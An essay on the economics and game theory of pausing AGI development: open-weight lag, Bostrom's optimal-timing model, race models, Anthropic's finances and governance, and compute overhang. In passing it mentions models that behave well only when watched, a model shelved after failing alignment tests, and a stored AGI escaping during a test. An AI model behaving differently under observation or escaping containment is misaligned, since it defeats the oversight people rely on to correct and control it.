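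The research group Epoch AI gets a similar result with its own index of general capability, on which open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is a little longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best proprietary models had six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the shorter estimates understate the lag. It was roughly four to six months on nine benchmarks with public data, but eight to ten months on eight benchmarks with private data.

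If a front-runner stopped at AGI, it would remain the only one with AGI for roughly as long as the lag. These figures probably underestimate that time. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Rivals can also test and imitate a model that is on sale, but not one that is kept secret. But even if secrecy made the four-month lag five times as long, it would be 20 months, which is less than Yudkowsky's two years and far less than the decades that an idle AGI might have to wait. Proprietary rivals would presumably reach AGI before the open-weight ones.

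### The odds over twenty years

The chance that AGI stays unused falls quickly as the number of holders grows. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of deploying its AGI in any given year. A single holder would have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of abstaining for 20 years. With five holders deciding independently, the chance that all of them abstain that long is about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). For that chance to be 90%, each holder's yearly chance of deploying would have to be about 0.1%.

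The 5% is invented, and the assumption of independence is wrong because holders watch each other and may sign the same treaty. If a treaty cut each holder's yearly chance of deploying to 1%, all five would abstain for 20 years with probability 0.37, about the same as a single holder at 5%. An accident with one AGI could have the same effect if it frightened everyone who had another. If the five always made the same choice, the chance of deployment would be no higher than with one holder. But holders can also make each other more likely to deploy. A rumour that one is about to deploy, even if false, gives the other four a reason to go first.

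The yearly chance wouldn't stay constant either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of agreements to restrain AI, starts with a follower that needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a 24-month pause that everyone obeys, the follower needs only 5.74 months. A pause in the model becomes easier to break the longer it lasts, so a holder who felt safe in the first year might not in the third.

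AGI is much more likely to stay unused over a short wait. With the original 5% annual chance for each holder, the probability that all five independent holders leave it unused for one year is 0.77. By this calculation, a plan to store AGI for decades would probably fail, but a plan to hold it for several months could work.

### Models that companies have held back

Companies do sometimes hold back models they have finished. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models, which are powerful tools for both attacking and defending computer systems. According to its announcement of the 5.2 versions in November 2026, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access, while everyone else gets Fable, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI shelved a model in September after it did badly in alignment tests.

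These cases are weaker evidence about AGI than they seem. Approved organisations use Mythos, and Anthropic can sell Fable to everyone else, so the restriction costs the company relatively little. A company that shut away its only AGI would give up much more.

Mythos also shows how quickly a restriction can become ineffective. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well on three new networks as Mythos 5, which dates from June 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so anyone can now download the model, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently. Anthropic's restriction gave defenders roughly five months to prepare, which they may have used well, but it was never going to last for years.

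### Bostrom's case for a short wait

The most detailed argument for delaying the use of a finished AGI is in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which favors only a brief delay. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that went well could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

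His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, with a yearly risk of death of around 0.07%, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. A launch with probability x of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true when x is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would drop to 33%.

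In practice developers can wait while the risk falls, so Bostrom's next model asks for how long. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before AGI (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and λ the rate at which safety research shrinks the remaining risk. People gain the most expected years of life if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ).

Until the risk falls to that level, another month of research saves more expected life than people lose by dying during the delay. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, λ is about 0.105 and P* is about 19%, so launching is optimal in the model despite an almost one-in-five chance of killing everyone. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column follows from the formula.

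| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

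A long wait is unnecessary when research is very fast and often pointless when it is very slow. The longest waits come when research moves at a moderate speed or the starting risk is extreme. Some of these results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. For example, if research makes no progress and the risk is 50%, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once, but it changes to never launching if people value each future year 3% less than the one before.

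Bostrom then asks when a pause would be most valuable. He thinks safety research would speed up sharply once AGI exists, because researchers could probe the actual system and use its help. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. He also assumes the 3% discount, a life twice as good after AGI as before, and a mild dislike of gambling with one's lifespan. If AGI is five years away and research removes 10% of the risk each year until then, the best wait after it arrives is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 20%, 1.3 years for 50%, and 3 years for 80%.

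Two of those numbers are the dates on which the first two bursts of research end. In the model, the best policy is to wait as long as research goes quickly and then launch, so the result depends on a schedule that Bostrom made up for illustration. Byrnes would expect a different schedule. He notes that doctors can study as many cancer patients as they like, which helps a great deal, but cancer is still a hard problem. If AGI is similar, the burst could be small, or it could end with researchers discovering that they have to start again.

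The burst also requires people to run the AGI. Bostrom's pause is a delay before wide deployment, during which researchers work with the system every day, so the pause needs strict limits on what they use the system for. This version of the model produces waits of several decades only if the starting risk is very high and ordinary death rates fall sharply before launch, for example because of a medical breakthrough.

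Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then take care over deploying it. In many of his scenarios, the best choice is to speed up AGI's arrival, which is close to the hurry that Byrnes objects to. Bostrom argues that a year of research reduces the risk more after AGI exists than before, while the same number of people die in either year. If this burst of progress is an illusion, his argument for reaching AGI quickly is much weaker.

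In a more realistic version, developers don't know the risk and have to test for it. A system with a 20% risk fails each test 20% of the time, so the tests can identify a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it doesn't. Bostrom adds that tests have value only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

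Waiting also carries a risk that his basic model leaves out, since the AGI itself can be dangerous in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the hazard of taking a further step in capability from the hazard of having reached the current level. A pause removes only the first. The second is modelled as h(F)e^(−S), which depends on the capability F already reached and shrinks as safety work S accumulates. Another month of delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of later development by more than the risk it adds through exposure to the current system. For a stored AGI, that exposure would include theft, misuse by staff and escape during a test, so poor storage could make a seemingly sensible wait a mistake.

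### What the model leaves out

Many readers objected that Bostrom's calculation includes only people now alive, and mostly only the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit, in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replied that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he sees the viewpoint behind his calculation as only one part of a more complex view, and that he wanted to work out what that part implies.

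One commenter supported him, arguing that most people do care mainly about those now living, and cited falling birth rates and a survey in which participants didn't find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. That may well be right about how people behave, but it doesn't justify accepting a 97% risk. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, the simple model implies that it would be worth killing 97% of people now so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. As one critic observed, most people would find this deal abhorrent, including many who care only about the living.

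In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström also says he thinks building superintelligence should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all. He calls the restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause, because Bostrom can always attribute the recommendations to the model. Bostrom does say that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself.

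These objections would all lengthen the wait. If future generations count, a few more years of ordinary deaths matter much less compared with extinction, and a 19% risk at launch looks indefensible. Bostrom argued in earlier work that very long delays can be worthwhile on that view. But a longer ideal wait is harder to maintain, because the critics' values don't affect how soon rivals catch up.

Bostrom describes one way an AGI might stay unused for too long. Whoever controls it might keep postponing the launch, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but it could happen if one developer or an international body had sole control.

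Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the front-runner uses up its lead to make it. Such a pause needs no new regulator and can't become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to wait too. Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months. A developer four months ahead could just about fit in the 3.6-month pause that is optimal in the milder cases of his model, but it couldn't wait 1.3 years unless its rivals also waited.

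## What slowing down costs a company, and when safety pays

A company that uses up its lead on safety work would probably lose customers first, because many buyers want the best model available and can easily switch to it. Anthropic experienced a mild version of this in 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering, links the company's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared badly with rivals'. Revenue still grew by about 47% that quarter, compared with 144% the quarter before.

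One weak summer slowed Anthropic's growth without shrinking its sales, but a longer weak period could lead to further losses. With fewer customers, a company has less money for chips, and investors who wanted rapid growth may back a rival instead. Researchers who want to work with the strongest models may also leave. The company then has less to spend on safety, and competitors have less reason to copy its practices.

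These losses could also compound. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. If that is right, a company that keeps its best model from its own researchers falls a little further behind every month.

### A race in which the fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition might push developers to neglect safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

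In the model, a team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The variable µ is how much skill matters in the race compared with cutting corners. When µ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

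Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how capable either of them is. They choose the same s, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/2. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

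se/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e).

With two teams, each chooses a safety level of s = µ/(2e), or takes full precautions if µ/(2e) is more than 1. If µ = 1.5 and e = 1, both choose s = 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. With n teams, s = µ/(ne). Safety falls as teams are added because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI riskier.

Knowledge changes the result. A team that knows its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. If everyone knows everything, only the gap ∆ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety to s − ∆. That is worth doing if s − ∆ is greater than (1 − e)s, or in other words if s is greater than ∆/e. The leader therefore cuts its safety to ∆/e, and a leader with a close rival takes hardly any precautions. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when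 µ is 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more hostility between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. Adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is never greater when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, than when they do.

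An experiment with human players supports part of this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also reacted to what their opponent had just done. The players were not running AI companies, but the result fits the model's prediction about weak teams.

### What later models change

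Real companies can watch their rivals and change speed, but the teams in the 2013 model make one choice and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can respond to each other at any moment. Safety advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low enough, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the speed of safety without a government forcing them to. At levels of danger in between, both racing and keeping to the speed of safety can be equilibria.

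With a constant yearly hazard λ, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β),

where α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Suppose that advancing together at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that safety moves half as fast. Pacing then pays better if the hazard is above 5% a year. The hazard has to be higher still before racing stops being an equilibrium, because each firm is also tempted to get ahead of the other.

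In this model, self-interest stops a firm only when the danger is high. The firms lose only their own profits in a disaster, so they stop at a higher level of risk than most other people would choose. Their executives also have to believe the danger is that high.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the cost of slowing alone. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Three companies each decide how much compute to put into making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. A company deciding for itself accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard, meaning the monthly risks added together, by at least

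Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. κ measures how much finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If the three companies set a single speed to maximise their joint profits, the threshold would be r, or 0.25% a month. The threshold is higher when they act separately because each company ignores part of the danger it adds and hopes to take the prize from the others.

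In Gan's main scenario, the period lasts 18 months if companies race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule shared by all companies, it lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals reduce the share of their compute used for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points to 57%. That is a large reduction, but by the model's formula the slower company's own chance of winning the market drops from one in three to about 1%.

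Gan chose the 75% and the 18 months for illustration, and set κ so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows what one company's restraint might achieve if companies race, but it can't show that they do. The effect is smaller if the initial danger is smaller.

Both of these later models also revise Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing a rival is close may tempt a company to cut corners. A company that can't see its rivals also can't tell whether they have slowed down. In Gan's model, if every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) has a similar result, in which firms that want to stop only if their rivals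 stop end up in a war of attrition when they can't observe each other well.

### Anthropic's bills

Anthropic's filings show how much money is at stake. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge for the increased value of notes convertible into Anthropic shares.

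The spending commitments matter more for a pause. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. A year's revenue at the third quarter's rate would be $68 billion. Dina (2026) reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Anthropic largely couldn't cancel its commitments, which then totaled $518 billion.

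A company can still afford a delay of some months. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and that its share offering in November raised another $81 billion. A company that stops training can also use its chips to run safety experiments or serve customers, which might even bring in more money for a while.

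A pause of several years would be harder for Anthropic to afford. More than $800 billion falls due after the first year, and the company presumably signed those contracts expecting much higher revenue. If it paused alone, rivals would have better models to sell by then. If everyone paused, it would keep its position in the market but might still not grow enough to pay what it owes.

### Who could decide to give up revenue

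Ordinary shareholders don't have enough votes to force Anthropic to end a costly pause. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats, elects a majority of the board. The Information had reported earlier, in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, that the founders' extra votes were meant to help protect them from outside shareholder pressure.

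Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' interests against its stated mission. The founders therefore have room to forgo revenue, probably more than the heads of most listed companies. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of that requirement.

That freedom has limits. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes divide the same way as the public's, so a quarrel over an expensive pause would give investors more say. Investors can also sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and makes pay in shares less attractive to staff. The arrangement also protects a decision to race as much as a decision to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule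 the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not a safety body.

### What the employees say

People who work at the companies describe the same pressure that appears in the models. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research by AI. The number of signatories has since grown to 1,386, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Legg, who doubted in 2008 that a safety-first group could win the race.

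Leo Gao of OpenAI writes in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the US government gets involved.

The signatories know the companies from the inside, so their account deserves weight. But it is also convenient for them, because it explains why they keep building something they consider dangerous. The pressure can't be absolute, because Amodei delayed a training run four months after signing, without waiting for anyone else.

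### What became of the promise to stop

A company can resist such pressure by deciding in advance when it will pause. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require. *Longitudinal review*, an anonymous critic's history of the company's commitments, quotes the wording "will pause training until" for cases where a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were in place. Supporters of such policies also hoped that governments would later make the same practices compulsory, a purpose the promises could serve even if companies were able to break them.

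Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world isn't safer if one company pauses while the others keep moving fast. The new version still provides for a delay while Anthropic has a lead, but the delay can end once that lead is gone.

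Kaplan's reasoning is close to Gan's, though in Gan's scenario one company's restraint makes the world somewhat safer. The old promise was weak because it required the most of Anthropic when rivals were close behind, which is also when keeping it would hurt the company most. The new promise requires nothing in that situation. A company with such a policy may avoid rushing when it has time to spare, but it hasn't promised to stop before AGI if someone else is about to reach it.

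The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the companies helped to create this problem. Quoted in *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, he says the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Amodei now wants a similar law. In his November essay, he asks for legislation to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This is much like the 2023 promise, but a law would also bind Anthropic's American rivals.

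In June, OpenAI also argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Amodei wants all developers to observe a two-to-three-month waiting period, but Anthropic will try only a 14-day version on its own, which gives a rough idea of how much acting alone matters.

### When safety pays

Safety can also help a company win business. A business that gives an AI agent access to its email and code doesn't want one that ignores instructions or attacks other people's computers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow its products or limit what it can earn from its best models. Consumers sometimes reward a principled stand too. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download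 charts in the days after the company refused demands from the Pentagon, though that dispute wasn't about whether its models were aligned.

Customers can reward only the safety they can see. A developer that stops its agent from deleting customers' files will sell more, because customers notice that fault. But they won't notice that a model behaves well only because it is being watched, or that it would become dangerous if it had far greater abilities. A pause is supposed to give researchers time to solve these problems, and a developer that leaves them unsolved may not lose any sales.

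Amodei argues that competition can improve safety even without much help from customers, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Competitors can also adopt published safety research. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

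This strategy probably works for practices that cost little compared with the value of a good researcher, such as publishing a risk report. It is harder to see how it could produce a pause, because a rival that copied a pause, unlike one that copied a safety test, would have to stop training and selling better models. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

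A company that slows down may lose ambitious engineers, but racing can also drive away the people who make it safer. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some of them because they think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

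OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is evidence that a company will sometimes put off a large financial gain. Altman said in September that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The delay has a real cost, since a listing can raise enormous sums, as Anthropic's did two months later. But OpenAI can still list in a later year, and postponing a share sale doesn't slow model training.

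When Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay on 30 November, the company's shares opened roughly 7% higher. Investors may have thought that a short delay was a cheap way to avoid an expensive accident, or that it made strict regulation less likely. They may also have been reacting to rumours, which had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. One morning's price isn't enough to separate these explanations, and it is very weak evidence of how investors would react to a two-year pause.

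### Whether the leaders are serving themselves

If safety can be profitable, a company may have selfish reasons to call for it. On 12 September, Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers that a new competitor can't, and a limit on capabilities could keep the leaders ahead.

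Berkowitz suggests the companies may also have asked for moderate rules to avoid harsher ones. Congress was under pressure to act before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

The companies' conduct since then offers evidence for both sides. Seventeen days after the four endorsements, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and two other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, has no penalties and no limit on speed. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But Anthropic has since unilaterally delayed a training run and is moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to work such as alignment and security.

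The leaders could be self-interested and still be right. In Gan's model, the slow common pace maximises the companies' joint profits, so an industry that cared only about profit would ask for a rule that also cuts the risk of catastrophe. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer teams usually makes the race safer. A law that kept newcomers out might therefore reduce the danger while treating them unfairly and enriching the incumbents.

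The charge is more useful as a reason to examine what a proposed rule would make the leaders give up. They would give up nothing under a licence that mainly burdens small developers, but a good deal under a limit on how fast the largest companies can train new models, especially if it applied before their rivals had agreed to it. Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets Sacks's challenge, but investors responded by buying the shares, so the delay can't show whether the company would accept a serious loss.

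## How access to computing hardware affects a pause

Developers need chips to keep working through a pause or to overtake a rival that has paused. Frontier models need specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100, and researchers count newer chips in H100-equivalents. Few companies make these chips or own many of them, so governments could enforce a pause by controlling access to them. But factories would keep making chips during a pause, which would make it harder to maintain and riskier to end.

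### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Training a leading model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost grows about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a company that spent $300 million on a leading model would need about $1 billion to train one a year later. The computing power used in training grows faster, about fivefold a year, because each dollar spent on AI chips also buys roughly 49% more performance every year.

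The final training run accounts for only part of a developer's compute spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre that draws 1.1 gigawatts costs about $35 billion to build.

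Very few organisations can pay for the computing hardware that frontier training requires. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A government that wanted to stop frontier training could therefore start with these five companies. It could also target chip production, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Carlsmith considers this narrow supply chain a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain AI.

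However, a limit on new chips might not affect the top AI companies immediately. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that these companies' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total supply, because they can take over chips that others were using. Once they have taken over most of those, their growth will depend much more directly on how many new chips the factories make.

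### What export controls have done to China

In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules in 2023 and later partly relaxed them. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind the best.

The United States still has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese companies as "compute-poor" and reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than two of them, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined.

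Yet the best Chinese model was only about three months behind the American ones in December 2026. Export controls seem to have limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best models are. One reason is that a follower can learn from the leader with little compute, for example by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

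Parrack thinks the compute gap will matter more as AI takes over research, because chips will then run the researchers as well as the experiments. On this view, the United States could slow down without losing its real advantage, which is having nine times as much compute as China rather than being a few months ahead. That advantage shrinks if China pools its chips and American companies don't. If five American companies split their country's compute equally, each would have less than twice as much as a single Chinese project.

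### Compute overhang

A pause on training doesn't by itself stop anyone from making chips or finding more efficient methods. The hardware and efficiency gains that build up unused during a pause are called compute overhang, and they would allow a sudden jump in progress when the pause ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction causes such a jump only if someone lifts or evades it suddenly and progress can catch up to where it would otherwise have been.

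Suppose the compute available for a training run grows g-fold a year, and better methods make each unit of it h times as effective. If a company delays a run by T years, the run can be larger in effect by a factor of

(g × h)^T.

The world's AI compute capacity grew about 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI measured. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, their combined growth is 7.8-fold a year, so a two-year delay allows a training run with about 61 times as much effective compute.

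The result depends heavily on whether a pause also covers chip production. If factories kept making chips at today's rate, the world's stock would grow about 2.2-fold in two years instead of 6.8-fold. The table gives the effective size of a training run after a two-year delay, compared with one today.

| What happens to chips | Research on efficiency stops too | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 10× a year |
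|---|---|---|---|
| Stock keeps growing 2.6× a year | 6.8× | 61× | 676× |
| Yearly production stays level | 2.2× | 20× | 223× |
| Production stops | 1× | 9× | 100× |

These jumps could be larger, because companies can also devote more of their chips to a single run or keep it going longer. The compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year, almost twice as fast as total capacity. With g = 5 and h = 3, the factor after two years is 225.

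The figures on the right of the table are probably too high for a real pause. Some efficiency gains come from methods that work better with more compute, so they depend on large training runs that a pause would forbid. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small runs but 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Much of the remaining efficiency gain seems to come from better data, which companies could keep collecting during a pause.

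Without a pause, AI would have become just as powerful, probably sooner. The extra danger from a pause comes from skipping the models in between. If developers go straight from today's models to one that is effectively 61 times larger, nobody will have had a chance to study a model ten times larger and see what went wrong with it. This is a serious objection to a pause for anyone who hopes to learn about alignment from slightly weaker systems.

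Regulators could end the pause in steps. If they let the effective size of training runs triple each time and required tests before the next increase, companies would need four steps to use up a 61-fold overhang. This wouldn't work if the pause collapsed and regulators lost control, for instance because one country discovered that another had been cheating. A limit on chip production would help even then, because companies would have fewer chips to train on, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

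### Why an agreement gets weaker as chips pile up

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* examines how this stockpiling affects an agreement between two countries. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. Both countries halt capability research but continue safety research and keep buying chips, so their compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year.

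If the follower secretly starts training again, it advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's methods, which closes about a tenth of the gap in capabilities each month. As the follower gets closer, there is less left to absorb, so it has to close the rest of the gap mostly through its own research. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

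In a simplified version of the model, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ,

where G is the gap, δ is the share of it that absorption closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. For a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up, δG/a is about 3.9 and δ about 0.13. After two years in which everyone obeys, G and δ are the same as before, but a is four times larger because research capacity has doubled twice. The formula now gives ln(1 + 3.9/4)/0.13, or about five months. The full model, in which the follower's research also speeds up as its models improve, gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two.

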